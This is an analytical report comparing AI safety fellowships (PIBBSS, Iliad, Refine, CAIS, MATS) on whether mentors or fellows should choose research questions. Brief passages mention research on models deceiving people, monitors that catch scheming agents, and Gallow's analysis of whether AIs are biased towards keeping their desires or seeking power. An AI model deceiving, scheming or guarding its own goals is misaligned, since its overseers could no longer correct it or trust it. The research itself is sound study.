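The 2022 organisers also sorted their projects by the part of alignment each was meant to help. This sorting is the most informative part of the three retrospectives because it suggests that the right amount of steering depends on the subject.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | How the organisers thought it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | About 5 | 4 | Among the most consistent |
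| Alignment of complex systems | About 4 | 3 | Among the most consistent |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | About 2 | 2 | Among the most consistent |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | About 5 | 5 | Uneven, with less excited mentors |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Useful, but no success rate given |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Useful, but no success rate given |

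The complex-systems projects tried to clarify how adaptive behaviour arises in systems with many interacting parts. Those on digital minds studied how sophisticated cognition works and the moral status of digital minds. These two groups and the agent foundations projects made up nine of the 18 projects. PIBBSS judged that this half of the portfolio made valuable progress most consistently, though only about half of these projects gained what the organisers called research momentum.

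The organisers explained that researchers in these areas study the same kind of question as researchers in neighbouring disciplines. Decision theorists, for example, already study what a consistent agent would do, and agent-foundations researchers describe the problem in many of the same terms. A fellow can therefore keep most of a question from their own discipline, and the programme only has to favour the versions that might matter for AI, an influence the organisers described as "gentle selection pressure". It hardly matters in such cases whether the mentor or the fellow proposes the question, because they want to know roughly the same thing.

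The organisers acknowledge that progress in these areas mostly helps alignment indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI systems will behave or by feeding into later work on interpretability. A fellow might write a good paper on the nature of goals that nobody ever uses to make a system safer. The finding also fits John Wentworth's complaint that researchers drift to problems on which they can make visible progress. Momentum is visible progress, and the fellows who gained it most reliably were working where their existing methods already applied. Their questions may still have been good ones, but their momentum isn't evidence of that.

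The five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment were much closer to the systems that companies build. They covered topics such as how models learn human values, how training shapes models and how models might deceive people, and fellows brought ideas from cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics. Some of these projects did well, but progress varied more and mentors were less excited about the results than in the rest of the portfolio. Fellows had to build much more of the vocabulary themselves. For example, an evolutionary biologist who wants to apply the idea of selection to a network has to decide what is being selected, what counts as a generation and what plays the part of a gene, because neither the biologist's training nor the mentor's covers these questions.

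The successful projects among the five prosaic ones came mainly from fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers called the correlation strong, but with five projects even a perfect match could easily be luck. For example, if two of the five fellows knew machine learning and only those two succeeded, there would be a one in ten chance of that match even if their knowledge made no difference. The gap in success rates between the two groups may also have been small. If two of the five prosaic projects gained momentum, their success rate was 40%, compared with roughly half of the nine projects in the other group.

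The organisers' account is credible because the mechanism makes sense and mentors noticed a difference too. But the mentors' lower excitement has another possible explanation. A mentor who works on current models can compare a fellow's project with a steady supply of papers by full-time machine-learning researchers, while a mentor in agent foundations has far fewer people to compare a fellow with. Work of the same quality could therefore look worse when it is about current models.

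If the organisers are right, a stricter mentor would not have solved the problem, because a biologist who doesn't know how training works will struggle to answer even a well-chosen question about it. The organisers responded mainly by planning to teach more machine learning and to give more weight to prior exposure to it when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. Selecting for prior exposure probably makes projects more likely to succeed, but it may also make them less novel, because a biologist who has already learned machine learning has probably picked up some of that field's ideas about which questions are worth asking.

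### Learning enough machine learning

PIBBSS tried to prepare its first fellows with a six-week reading group on AI risk before the summer of 2022, followed by an opening retreat near Oxford with introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The organisers thought they had done better than expected at explaining AI risk to newcomers. They had much less success with technical machine learning, which is hard to pick up from a reading list. For the following year, they planned to add teaching on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability.

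A neuroscientist in the 2023 cohort seems to have learned the limits of the analogy with brains by working on it. In a comment that Nora and Dusan printed anonymously, this fellow said that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability and that some might never be useful there. The fellow still thought that some regularities found in biological networks might also exist in artificial ones, and that a geometric way of studying the joint activity of many neurons looked promising. The fellow now expected a successful project to combine several methods, including some from mechanistic interpretability.

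It's a small example of what an outsider can find out in three months. Before the fellowship, the neuroscientist could presumably have argued in general terms that brains and artificial networks are alike. Afterwards they had a better idea of which parts of neuroscience to apply to artificial networks. The comment doesn't name the methods that failed, though, so the next neuroscientist can't learn much from it.

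It also doesn't show who should have chosen the question. A mentor in interpretability might have predicted the difficulty and saved the fellow some weeks. But a mentor who knew no neuroscience would have been guessing which methods were worth trying, and could have ruled out the geometric approach along with the others.

By 2024 more of the fellows' projects were about current machine-learning systems, a change that was later debated as a possible drift towards the mainstream. In the feedback PIBBSS collected that year, the things to improve included more technical support for experiments. Evidently some fellows could design an experiment on a language model but needed help to run it.

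#### A course before the research

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, has tried teaching people before they start mentored research. It also runs the ILIAD conference, where Wentworth met his physicists. Iliad's *Announcing*, the post that opened applications in early 2026, describes splitting an earlier pilot residency with PIBBSS into two programmes. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long taught course, and the Iliad Fellowship is three months of individual research under a mentor, in collaboration with PrincInt. Someone who did very well in the April course could start research in June.

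Iliad planned a four-week course of 20 modules, one for each working day, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. It chose 16 people from 40 applicants for the April cohort, mainly for their mathematical expertise. The cohort covered learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and debate, among other subjects. The organisers told applicants to expect "more math and less coding" than in ARENA, a better-known course in the engineering side of alignment research.

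One of the 20 days addresses the weakness PIBBSS found in 2022. Participants split into two tracks by experience and learn to train a neural network, rent computing power and keep track of experiments. In the afternoon they study how developers turn a network into a modern language model. Iliad published all of these materials in May 2026, so other programmes can reuse them. One day may be enough for a physicist to understand a mentor's proposal and ask a sensible question about it, though not to become a machine-learning researcher.

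A course also steers people, because newcomers learn from the curriculum what the problems are before they choose one. Adam Shimi's worry about inherited assumptions applies here too, but less than it does to a single mentor. About 20 people contributed to the materials. The introductory day covers different views of how hard alignment is, and the day on mechanistic interpretability ends with a discussion of the main criticisms of the field. A fellow who has heard a dozen researchers defend different approaches is better able to disagree with the one who becomes their mentor.

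There are no results yet on whether fellows who take the course do better research. Participants in April generally liked it and recommended it, though the teaching was uneven and some were unconvinced by the choice of topics. These problems are understandable, given how quickly the organisers put the course together. Iliad (2026) reported in August that staff had written almost every module of the first course no more than two days before teaching it. In the summer fellowship, they did not decide what fellows should deliver until the programme was well under way.

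Any future comparison will also be hard to interpret, because the course is partly an entrance test. An Iliad staff member told one applicant that the fellowship was hard to get into without substantial maths-heavy research experience or doing well in the course. Fellows who come through the course will therefore have done well in it, and they might have done good research without it.

Iliad soon stopped keeping strictly to the sequence. In Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the autumn fellowship and the September course shared a starting date and a London office, and fellows could drop in on lectures. Iliad (2026) then added three more fellowship cohorts, two of which were to start alongside a course. Iliad cited short timelines for advanced AI as its reason for bringing people in sooner. Fellows already working on a project can still learn from the lectures, but the lectures come too late to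 help them much in choosing the question.

This format may also not suit the people PIBBSS was set up for. Iliad selects people from mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, who already have much of the background alignment theory needs. An ecologist or a political theorist could gain more from an introductory month but probably couldn't follow this one. A version for them would need less mathematics and more than one day on how AI models work.

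#### Whether coding agents have lowered the barrier

AI coding agents can now write and run much of the code for a small machine-learning experiment, which may have made prosaic work easier for outsiders. No fellowship seems to have published figures that would show this, and the PIBBSS retrospectives stop at the end of 2024, so what follows is inference.

The fellows who wanted technical support in 2024 would probably need less of it today. A linguist who wants to know whether a model treats two grammatical constructions alike can describe the test to an AI agent and have a first result the same afternoon. The agent can also explain an unfamiliar method as often as the linguist likes, which no mentor has time to do. This could save several weeks of a three-month project, and would let fellows try questions they would once have abandoned for lack of a programmer.

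But the 2022 organisers said their fellows lacked concepts more than code. The fellows needed to work out what in a network corresponded to something in biology or physics. A geneticist, for example, might suspect that training for helpfulness also promotes traits that nobody selected for. An agent could train a hundred small networks and plot which traits rise together. The geneticist would still have to decide whether the pattern resembles linked genes or arises because two behaviours rely on the same part of the network, and if they can't tell, the agent may help them reach a wrong conclusion faster.

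Iliad still spends a day on machine-learning engineering, so its staff evidently think people should learn the basics themselves. They are more relaxed about gaps in mathematics. When an applicant asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based courses would be enough, an organiser said they would, and that "Claude can fill in the rest". This was a brief, cheerful reply rather than a tested admissions policy. Coding agents have probably made mentors less necessary for running experiments, but no less useful for deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

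### Papers, posts and project reports

In 2022 the PIBBSS organisers were happier with the fellows' research than with how much of it others could read by the end of the summer. They named the shortage of written work as one of the main things to improve, perhaps the main one, and partly blamed the pull of academic papers. Doctoral students usually get no credit for a forum post, so they can reasonably hold back an idea until it is ready for referees. Academic and professional commitments can also reduce the time a fellow gives to the project.

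A reader of the retrospective asked why it didn't link to the projects the organisers had praised. An organiser gave several reasons besides academic publishing. Some fellows were still working and wanted to wait until their results were more mature, and others were checking whether publication could do harm. Some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research and might never lead to a public document. PIBBSS had also let each fellow and mentor decide the form and content of their output.

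The delay makes the 2022 results harder to check. Few outsiders could read the work behind the claim that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, though at least one team had posted updates on the Alignment Forum. The delay also slows the research. Other alignment researchers can't point out a mistake in a draft they haven't seen, and by the time a journal accepts the paper, the fellow has long since left the programme.

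Papers do have advantages for this kind of fellowship. PIBBSS wanted to build links between alignment and other disciplines, and biologists are more likely to read a biology journal than the Alignment Forum. Referees from the home discipline can also catch mistakes that alignment researchers would miss. A fellow could get criticism from both groups by posting a rough version before submitting the paper, but only if the home discipline tolerates this. Iliad is incubating a journal for alignment research, which might eventually give academics formal credit for such work, but it will be years before a neuroscience hiring committee gives a new journal much weight.

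For 2023 the organisers introduced three written project reports, due at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. In each, fellows set out their goal, plan and progress. They also had to explain how the research was supposed to reduce the risks from AI and write a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and described the likely causes. The fellowship closed with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

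The reports seem to be a good compromise between steering and autonomy. A fellow who has to explain in June how a study of ant colonies would make AI safer may notice that the explanation doesn't work and still have time to choose another question themselves. The pre-mortem is particularly useful for fellows working from an analogy, because the most likely cause of failure is usually that the two things are less alike than they look. These benefits depend on someone reading the reports and objecting to them, because a newcomer can easily make a persuasive case for an irrelevant project.

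Nora and Dusan believed that the reports had increased the amount and quality of the written work, and they were considerably more excited about the research than in the previous year. Their list of 18 fellows marks only one as having submitted no written work. But they had also changed several other things. Fellows spent the second half of the programme together in the Prague office, where attendance had been optional in 2022. The symposium gave everyone a deadline. The average fellow also had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, which could by itself explain much of the improvement.

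Shared offices became more important each year. In 2024 the whole three-month fellowship took place in London, at an office where many other AI safety researchers worked. PIBBSS reported that this cohort was better integrated with the wider field than the previous one. That helps newcomers who need criticism, but it also means they hear every day what other people in the office consider important. Even if a mentor takes care not to push a biologist towards language models, office conversations about them may have more influence than the mentor does.

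### How much steering a pairing involved

Several of the mentors Nora and Dusan quoted did little steering. One, whose fellow had sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week, said the outcome was close to the best they could have hoped for, with "very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another described meetings in which the fellow reported his findings and the mentor encouraged him to continue and offered resources and contacts. This mentor had started with only a general excitement about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned that into several possible projects, picked one of the most promising and carried it out.

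In that last case the fellow chose the question within a broad area the mentor supplied. A third mentor listed what they had learned from a fellow, including a theorem about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. In the 2022 projects meant mainly to inform a mentor's research, by contrast, the mentor presumably had a good deal of influence over the topic. PIBBSS counted all of these as pairings, and in 2023 it also let a handful of fellows work without a mentor.

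Even the most independent fellows could not work on whatever they liked. PIBBSS required each project to connect the fellow's own field with AI safety when it announced the first fellowship. The interviews probably also kept out applicants whose interests seemed irrelevant. Mentors can be more relaxed in weekly meetings when the programme has already turned away the proposals that would have needed the most correction.

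Fellows with little research experience had a harder time in 2022, and the organisers thought more structure would have helped them. PIBBSS then became less willing to accept people below graduate level, and the cohorts of 2023 and 2024 were each more senior than the one before. A late-stage doctoral student has already learned to break a large question into smaller ones and to drop an approach that isn't working, and may need a mentor mainly for facts about alignment, such as which ideas people have already tried. Someone straight out of an undergraduate degree has to learn how to do research and the facts about alignment at the same time, and a well-defined question from a mentor removes one of the difficulties.

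The good reviews of 2023 and 2024 therefore come from fellows who were increasingly able to manage without much steering. These reviews support pairing experienced researchers with someone who knows the field, but not giving those researchers a fixed list of projects, and they are a poor guide to how beginners would do with the same freedom. Mentors may also prefer fellows who take up little of their time. A mentor who says that a project succeeded with hardly any guidance is praising the fellow, but can't know whether a few pointed objections in the second week would have made the project better.

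None of the three retrospectives records who first proposed each question, so nobody can separate the mentors' ratings of steered projects from their ratings of projects the fellow brought. PIBBSS could easily start collecting this, because it already asks fellows for a written report at the beginning of the programme. The report could include a line on where the question came from and how much it had changed since the application. With about 20 fellows in a cohort, a pattern would take several years to emerge, and the more experienced fellows would still be more likely to bring their own questions. But the organisers could at least compare fellows of similar experience.

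## What happened when fellows set their own questions

It is fairly clear that participants did much of the choosing themselves in three cases: Refine in 2022, the CAIS philosophy fellowship in 2023, and a few PIBBSS fellows who worked without a mentor, also in 2023. These cases cover only about 20 people in total, and in each one the organisers were judging their own programme.

### Refine: five participants and no new agenda

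Adam Shimi hoped that Refine's participants would develop their own radically different agendas, as John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy had done. The participants studied for two weeks, then spent ten weeks bringing Shimi ideas to criticise. Shimi and the participant dropped an idea if it was irrelevant, if it wasn't a priority, or if neither could see how to extend it. Otherwise, the participant started the next round from what they had learned from the criticism.

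Shimi didn't want participants to feel constantly judged while they did this. According to Conjecture's essay on the programme, he planned to evaluate them at selection and again after they finished, and in between to think only about how to help them.

A few weeks after the cohort ended, Shimi reported in *What I Learned Running Refine* that two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though neither idea was radically different from established approaches. A third was still building an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping other people into alignment research), and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure.

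The participants were much happier. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum, or roughly once per person every two or three weeks. One post was about tying a model's internal representations to human ones, and another was about the implications of treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the alignment problem deeply by the end. Others were negative, but Shimi gave the praise more weight because the field is generally so critical. Even so, the praise is weak evidence of what Refine taught, since some participants had worked in alignment before they arrived.

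#### Why Shimi thought it failed

Shimi's explanation was that Refine had never pushed hard enough for unusual agendas, starting with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (a community concerned with clear reasoning, where much early writing on alignment appeared). The applicants were alike in many ways, so Refine was never going to bring in a linguist or a sociologist.

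He also thought he should have selected harder for four traits an independent researcher needs: the desire to start on conceptual alignment at once, and the ability to put up with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most of the five did well on these, but each had at least one to improve.

The last problem was the teaching, which had centred on discussing a few of Shimi's own ideas about how to study alignment and giving feedback on whatever participants proposed. He now thought it should have begun with a broad survey of existing research, explicit exercises, and an attempt to find as many holes as possible in existing accounts of the problem. Participants could then have put their ideas in a form relevant to alignment themselves, leaving Shimi with less translating to do.

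Each of these is plausible, but the remedies conflict. A sociologist who has never read about alignment is unlikely to want to work on it immediately and alone, so recruiting more widely makes the selection criteria harder to meet. And a broad introduction to the field exposes newcomers to the assumptions that Refine was meant to protect them from. When planning the incubator, Adam Shimi warned that experience with alignment might be a handicap if it came with too strong a commitment to one view of the problem. Four of the five people he then chose already had such experience, and he later wished he had taught them more of what was already known in the field. He had apparently come to think that ignorance of existing work was a bigger obstacle than attachment to it.

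#### Was the standard too high?

Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi took a kinder view in a later online exchange. This person expected very few genuinely new directions even from a programme that did everything right, and thought the most common success would be a variation on current approaches. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas would probably count as successes. The other person wanted to ask established researchers whether participants were well on the way to promising new directions. Both thought the programme was clearly too short, though a longer one would have to be very good to justify keeping people from other things they might do.

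When Shimi first advertised Refine, the goal for the end of the three months was an idea promising enough to fund for another six. That was a reasonable goal for twelve weeks, and two of the five fellows may have met it. An agenda like Kosoy's takes years to develop, so nobody could have recognised one a few weeks after the programme closed.

Shimi himself came to doubt the goal for a different reason. Training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this might be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and preferred to work on it.

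#### What 0 out of 5 can prove

If Refine's method gave each participant a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Even 20% would be a very high rate, since the field has only a handful of such agendas. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, and its last column shows how many participants in a row would have to fail to rule out each rate at 95% confidence.

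| True success rate | Chance that all five fail | Failures in a row needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%, which nobody expected anyway. To rule out even a 10% rate, Conjecture would have needed six cohorts of the same size with no successes. The evidence is weaker still because the five results weren't independent. All the participants had the same mentor and the same two weeks of teaching, so a flaw in either could have held them all back.

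A single success wouldn't have settled much either, since 1 out of 5 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The survey has the same weakness, since five recommendations out of five are compatible with a long-run recommendation rate of only 55%.

Refine therefore provides almost no evidence about how often a generalist mentor can help someone develop a new agenda. It provides even less about biologists or philosophers who bring questions from their own disciplines, because hardly anyone at Refine was in that position. Its most useful evidence is about recruitment. The organiser wanted unfamiliar ideas and let participants propose whatever they liked, but still ended up with research close to established approaches after advertising in the usual places. Replying to comments on the retrospective, Shimi said the main thing Refine could still have added to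 the other programmes was reaching people with very different backgrounds, and that PIBBSS might manage this anyway.

### The CAIS philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recruited from outside the usual places, advertising for a *Research Fellow* in August 2022 on a job site for academic philosophers. Doctoral students, graduates and professors could apply to work in San Francisco from 9 January to 4 August 2023, and needed no experience of AI. The fellowship paid $60,000, plus $20,000 for housing. Per month, that is about twice the stipend PIBBSS offered in London in 2026, and enough to attract people with permanent academic posts.

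CAIS promised to help fellows "shape and execute your own research projects" on a topic related to AI safety. Its suggested topics included how to build moral uncertainty into an AI's decisions, whether competition undermines AI systems that avoid seeking power, and whether the existing arguments about existential risk had substantial flaws. By suggesting the last topic, CAIS openly invited fellows to disagree with the people funding them. A reader commenting on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety* offered a list of alignment problems suited to philosophers, and an organiser promised to look at it. So fellows chose their own topics, but within a range CAIS had set and with suggestions from people already in the field.

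The fellows also received a good deal of teaching before and during their research. CAIS designed its introduction for people who knew nothing about AI, and followed it with seminars, reading groups and guest lectures. Of the 13 guest speakers on CAIS's programme page, nine were philosophers or ethicists and four were machine-learning researchers, including two from DeepMind. The philosophers therefore heard from more speakers in their own discipline than in the one they were entering. Much of the feedback also came from within the fellowship. One fellow thanked ten people by name, including several other fellows, in a paper written largely during the programme.

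#### What they chose to write about

In its end-of-year newsletter, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported 21 papers from a dozen philosophers, along with three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, two books and various op-eds. By 2026 it counted more than 25 papers. Some of the increase is probably due to journals being slow to publish.

Between February and October 2023, CAIS listed 13 papers and drafts by title. By a rough sorting, about ten address problems that alignment researchers were already discussing, such as how to build an AI that accepts being shut down, or what happens when several powerful AI systems compete. The rest are closer to ordinary philosophy of science and mind. Jacqueline Harding, for instance, published a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* on what it means for a language model to represent something.

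Most fellows, then, used philosophical methods on questions from the alignment field. There are several possible reasons. Philosophers like to find flaws in other people's arguments, and the alignment literature had many arguments that no philosopher had checked. The fellows had learned from the introductory reading which claims mattered. Some may also have been thinking about their next job, since the advertisement mentioned full-time research posts at CAIS for the best performers.

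Prizes gave fellows another reason to choose a topic. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, both fellows, wrote their paper on language agents for a contest on AI worldviews run by Open Philanthropy, which had also recommended the $1,433,000 grant that funded the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. The paper suggests that language agents, systems built around a language model that plans in ordinary words, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. That conclusion did little to flatter a funder worried about the risk, so the contest may have influenced the paper's topic more than its answer.

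#### Gallow's draft and its readers

For his project, J. Dmitri Gallow chose instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a subject of study, had used the thesis to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Gallow posted his draft on LessWrong, where readers criticised it at length.

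Gallow first separated two claims that Bostrom had run together. It may be useful to have resources, but it doesn't follow that it is rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet most people sensibly don't try to become one. He then used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test the second claim:

1. Give an AI's desires as a number for every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes it wants more.
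2. Draw those numbers at random, so that nothing favours one outcome over another and the number for one world tells you nothing about the number for any other.
3. Present the AI with a choice between N acts and ask which one would be rational.
4. If an act's chance of being chosen is above 1/N, rationality alone creates a bias towards it.

Gallow found that the AI is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best.

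At least two readers quickly objected to the second step, because an AI that values one world will probably value a very similar world too. One of them thought the only sensible way to assign probabilities to an AI's goals was to look at how developers train it. Another reader argued that Gallow had answered the wrong question. He had proved that, given any two complete plans, some kinds of agent are equally likely to prefer either one, but it matters more whether most of the best plans begin in the same way. If ten plans have equal chances of being the AI's favourite and eight of them begin by improving its technology, the AI will begin that way 80% of the time, even though no single plan has an advantage. Gallow had already accepted that a first step that opens up more choices has an advantage because it appears in more plans. He replied that such plans also leave more to chance, which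 counts against them, and that he had "no idea" which effect would be stronger.

One reader found the paper too hard to follow and asked for a two- or three-page introduction. They had not changed their mind about instrumental convergence, mostly because they hadn't understood the argument. A philosopher writing for philosophers can easily be too hard to follow for the people whose beliefs the work is supposed to correct. Other readers liked the draft, and one concluded that instrumental convergence alone was too weak to support much of the reasoning on LessWrong.

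A mentor who worked on formal models of AI could have raised the main objections in January, before Gallow had proved anything. The same mentor might also have considered the thesis settled and suggested another topic, and then nobody would have separated the two claims so carefully. Later philosophical papers on power-seeking AI cite Gallow for that distinction. CAIS, which was not a neutral judge, listed the draft among the top safety papers of 2023 in its newsletter on machine-learning safety.

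Posting drafts was an easy substitute for a specialist mentor. CAIS listed Gallow's draft in mid-June, which left about seven weeks of the fellowship for responses. William D'Alessandro, another fellow, argued that an AI built to follow strict moral duties could be dangerous. If avoiding harm matters far more than doing good, the AI might conclude that it would be better if nobody had children. A reader pointed to their own earlier paper with a related argument, and D'Alessandro, who had expected that such work existed, promised to incorporate it. But forum readers comment late, aren't obliged to comment at all, and disagree with one another. Six weeks into the fellowship, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, posted *There are no coherence theorems*, which argued that alignment researchers had relied for about 15 years on theorems that don't exist. One reader on the EA Forum praised it for showing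 that a leading figure could be confidently wrong, and another replied that the post itself was wrong.

#### Did they stay, and did anyone use the work?

CAIS seems to have published no survey of the fellows, whose public remarks are mostly about their research. Some kept working on AI. On LessWrong, EJT describes earlier work on the moral importance of future generations and says that future work will mostly be about AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by two former fellows, takes up a question more like one philosophers would ask unprompted. It examines what "AI safety" means and should mean, and argues for judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits.

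It's hard to know how much of this the fellowship caused. According to Rutgers University, Kirk-Giannini had already become interested in emerging technologies as a graduate student and had turned part of his research towards AI and ethics. Thornley came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which CAIS's advertisement listed among the organisations that wanted philosophers with experience of AI safety. Unlike the PIBBSS fellows who had barely heard of AI risk, these two may mainly have needed seven free months.

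CAIS had two stated purposes for the research. One was to produce concepts that would guide technical work, but the number of papers doesn't show whether any engineer changed an experiment because of them. The other was to interest more academic philosophers in AI safety. There is better evidence of success here, because a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, edited by Kirk-Giannini and CAIS's director Dan Hendrycks, received more than 30 papers. Academics submit to special issues partly to publish in a good journal, but they still had to write about AI safety to be accepted.

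The organisers had said they would be excited to run the programme again the following year if it went well. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calls it a success, and its *CAIS Field Building* page now lists the programme as a past project. The 2026 successor programme gave economists and lawyers at least as much freedom to choose their questions, but asked for results sooner, preferring research that could produce something within three to six months.

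### PIBBSS fellows without mentors

The third case is the closest to a comparison, because the 2023 PIBBSS cohort included fellows with and without mentors. Nora and Dusan wrote that "a handful" of the 18 fellows pursued their own research without a mentor. Most of the 11 mentors had one fellow and some had two, so at least 13 fellows had a mentor and probably between two and five did not.

These few fellows could work alone only if the organisers were excited about their proposed directions and had enough evidence that they could work independently. Afterwards the organisers thought the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors. They didn't name the fellows or report their results separately.

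Fellows without a mentor still shared the reading groups, retreats, talks and Prague office with the rest of the cohort, and the organisers met them from time to time and commented on their project reports. The organisers were in effect part-time generalist mentors, so PIBBSS was testing whether a strong researcher could manage without a specialist mentor.

Even with full results, the two groups would be hard to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest fellows succeed 60% of the time with or without a mentor, while everyone else succeeds 30% of the time with one and 10% without. Suppose also that PIBBSS lets four of its strongest fellows work alone and gives mentors to the other 14, of whom four are equally strong. The fellows working alone would succeed 60% of the time and the rest about 39%. Mentors would seem to do harm, although they triple the success rate of the ten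 weaker fellows and hurt nobody. If PIBBSS then let everyone work alone, the cohort's success rate would fall from 43% to 32%.

A fair test would give mentors to a randomly chosen half of the eligible fellows, but this is impractical with perhaps four eligible people a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, PIBBSS would need nearly 100 fellows in each group, which would take about 50 years.

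The organisers' verdict still supports a narrower conclusion, that a programme needn't turn away a senior applicant with a promising question just because it has no suitable mentor. The organisers had a reason to favour this conclusion, since it lets them admit more people, but they also saw the fellows' reports and would presumably have noticed if a project had gone badly wrong.

### Free choice and familiar questions

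Fellows who set their own questions produced less novel work than defenders of autonomy might have hoped. At Refine, the participants who had settled on an idea ended up near existing approaches. At CAIS, most of the listed papers dealt with problems the field already recognised. Specialist mentors didn't choose the questions in either programme, so Shimi's worry that newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions can't be the whole explanation. People also learn what counts as a good question from reading lists, colleagues and funders, and most of Refine's participants had learned it before they applied.

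The CAIS fellows did bring something new in their methods. Alignment researchers had discussed instrumental convergence for years, but few would have tested it as Gallow did. The philosophers could do this because they arrived with a developed way of working and kept writing for journals that rewarded it. Refine's participants had less of this to rely on.

The CAIS work also has the strongest claim to relevance of the three. If a widely used argument for AI risk is wrong, alignment researchers should want to know, so a fellow who disputes it doesn't need to persuade anyone that the question matters. The claim is weaker if nobody bases technical decisions on the argument. For Refine, the evidence of relevance is that Shimi expected most or all of the participants to go on to make relevant contributions. For the PIBBSS fellows who worked alone, the only evidence is that the organisers were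 excited about their proposals, which was a condition of admission.

Refine was the clearest case of participants being satisfied with a programme that missed its stated goal. Five people highly recommended it, while its organiser, Shimi, scored it at zero. Both judgements can be right, because the participants compared Refine with what they would otherwise have done that autumn, while Shimi compared their research with the most original agendas in the field. Someone can learn a great deal in three months, meet dozens of useful people and write five posts without coming close to a new approach to alignment.

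## What mentor-led programmes, employers and funders say

For summer 2026, MATS planned a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, about six times as many fellows as PIBBSS takes. MATS is towards the steered end of the range. Each mentor's stream has its own research agenda, and applicants apply to the streams that interest them. In its advice to applicants, MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. A biologist therefore has to find a mentor whose agenda has room for one.

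### How MATS fits people to mentors

MATS mentors read the applications to their own streams, often require interviews or work tests, and rank the applicants they would like to work with. MATS then matches mentors and applicants using both groups' rankings.

According to MATS's own analysis of its summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. A language model graded applications against set criteria, and the roughly 600 highest scorers went on to the mentors. In the empirical track, for people who run machine-learning experiments, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research skills part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant.

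Under this formula, a biologist with a perfect research score but experience in a distant field got as much credit for research as a machine-learning researcher with 60 out of 100. Machine-learning engineering also made up half of the technical score. The discount is reasonable if fellows are to start on a mentor's project in the first weeks. But it counts against the people most likely to bring an unfamiliar question, before any mentor has read their application. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, and for the winter 2027 round it gave empirical applicants standardised tests of research taste and technical skill.

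Once fellows arrive, the amount of steering depends on the mentor. One MATS mentor told applicants that they "should not expect to work on your own research idea" and that they would choose from a list of concrete projects. In another stream, listed on MATS's empirical research page, everyone works on the same project, building monitors that catch AI agents scheming. That mentor still gives fellows a lot of freedom in day-to-day decisions and hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than the mentor does. Anthropic's researchers run a stream in which fellows hear project pitches, may pitch their own ideas, and have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. A mentor in MATS's strategy track has a looser arrangement, starting with the fellow's interests before the two pick a broad area from a few directions the mentor wants to pitch.

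The mentor's agenda limits the choice even in that last case, but a fellow who applied because of the agenda may not feel limited. Much of the steering at MATS happens when people decide where to apply and mentors decide whom to take.

MATS fellows in the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 will receive housing, meals, travel and $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, about twice what PIBBSS pays in Cape Town. Those on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentoring, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. MATS expects fellows to become more independent over time.

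### What the outcome figures measure

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Of its 631 alumni, 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Its alumni and their mentors have produced more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations.

These are impressive figures for a training programme, but they don't show that mentors chose better questions than the fellows would have. MATS took about one applicant in 18 in summer 2026, and many of the people it picks would probably have found work in the field without it. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, though it would measure the effect of the whole programme, not just the mentors' steering. The publications average about 80 citations each, which suggests that other researchers find the work relevant. But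 citations are a poor measure of novelty, because a competent paper on a popular topic has more potential readers than an original one on a topic nobody else studies.

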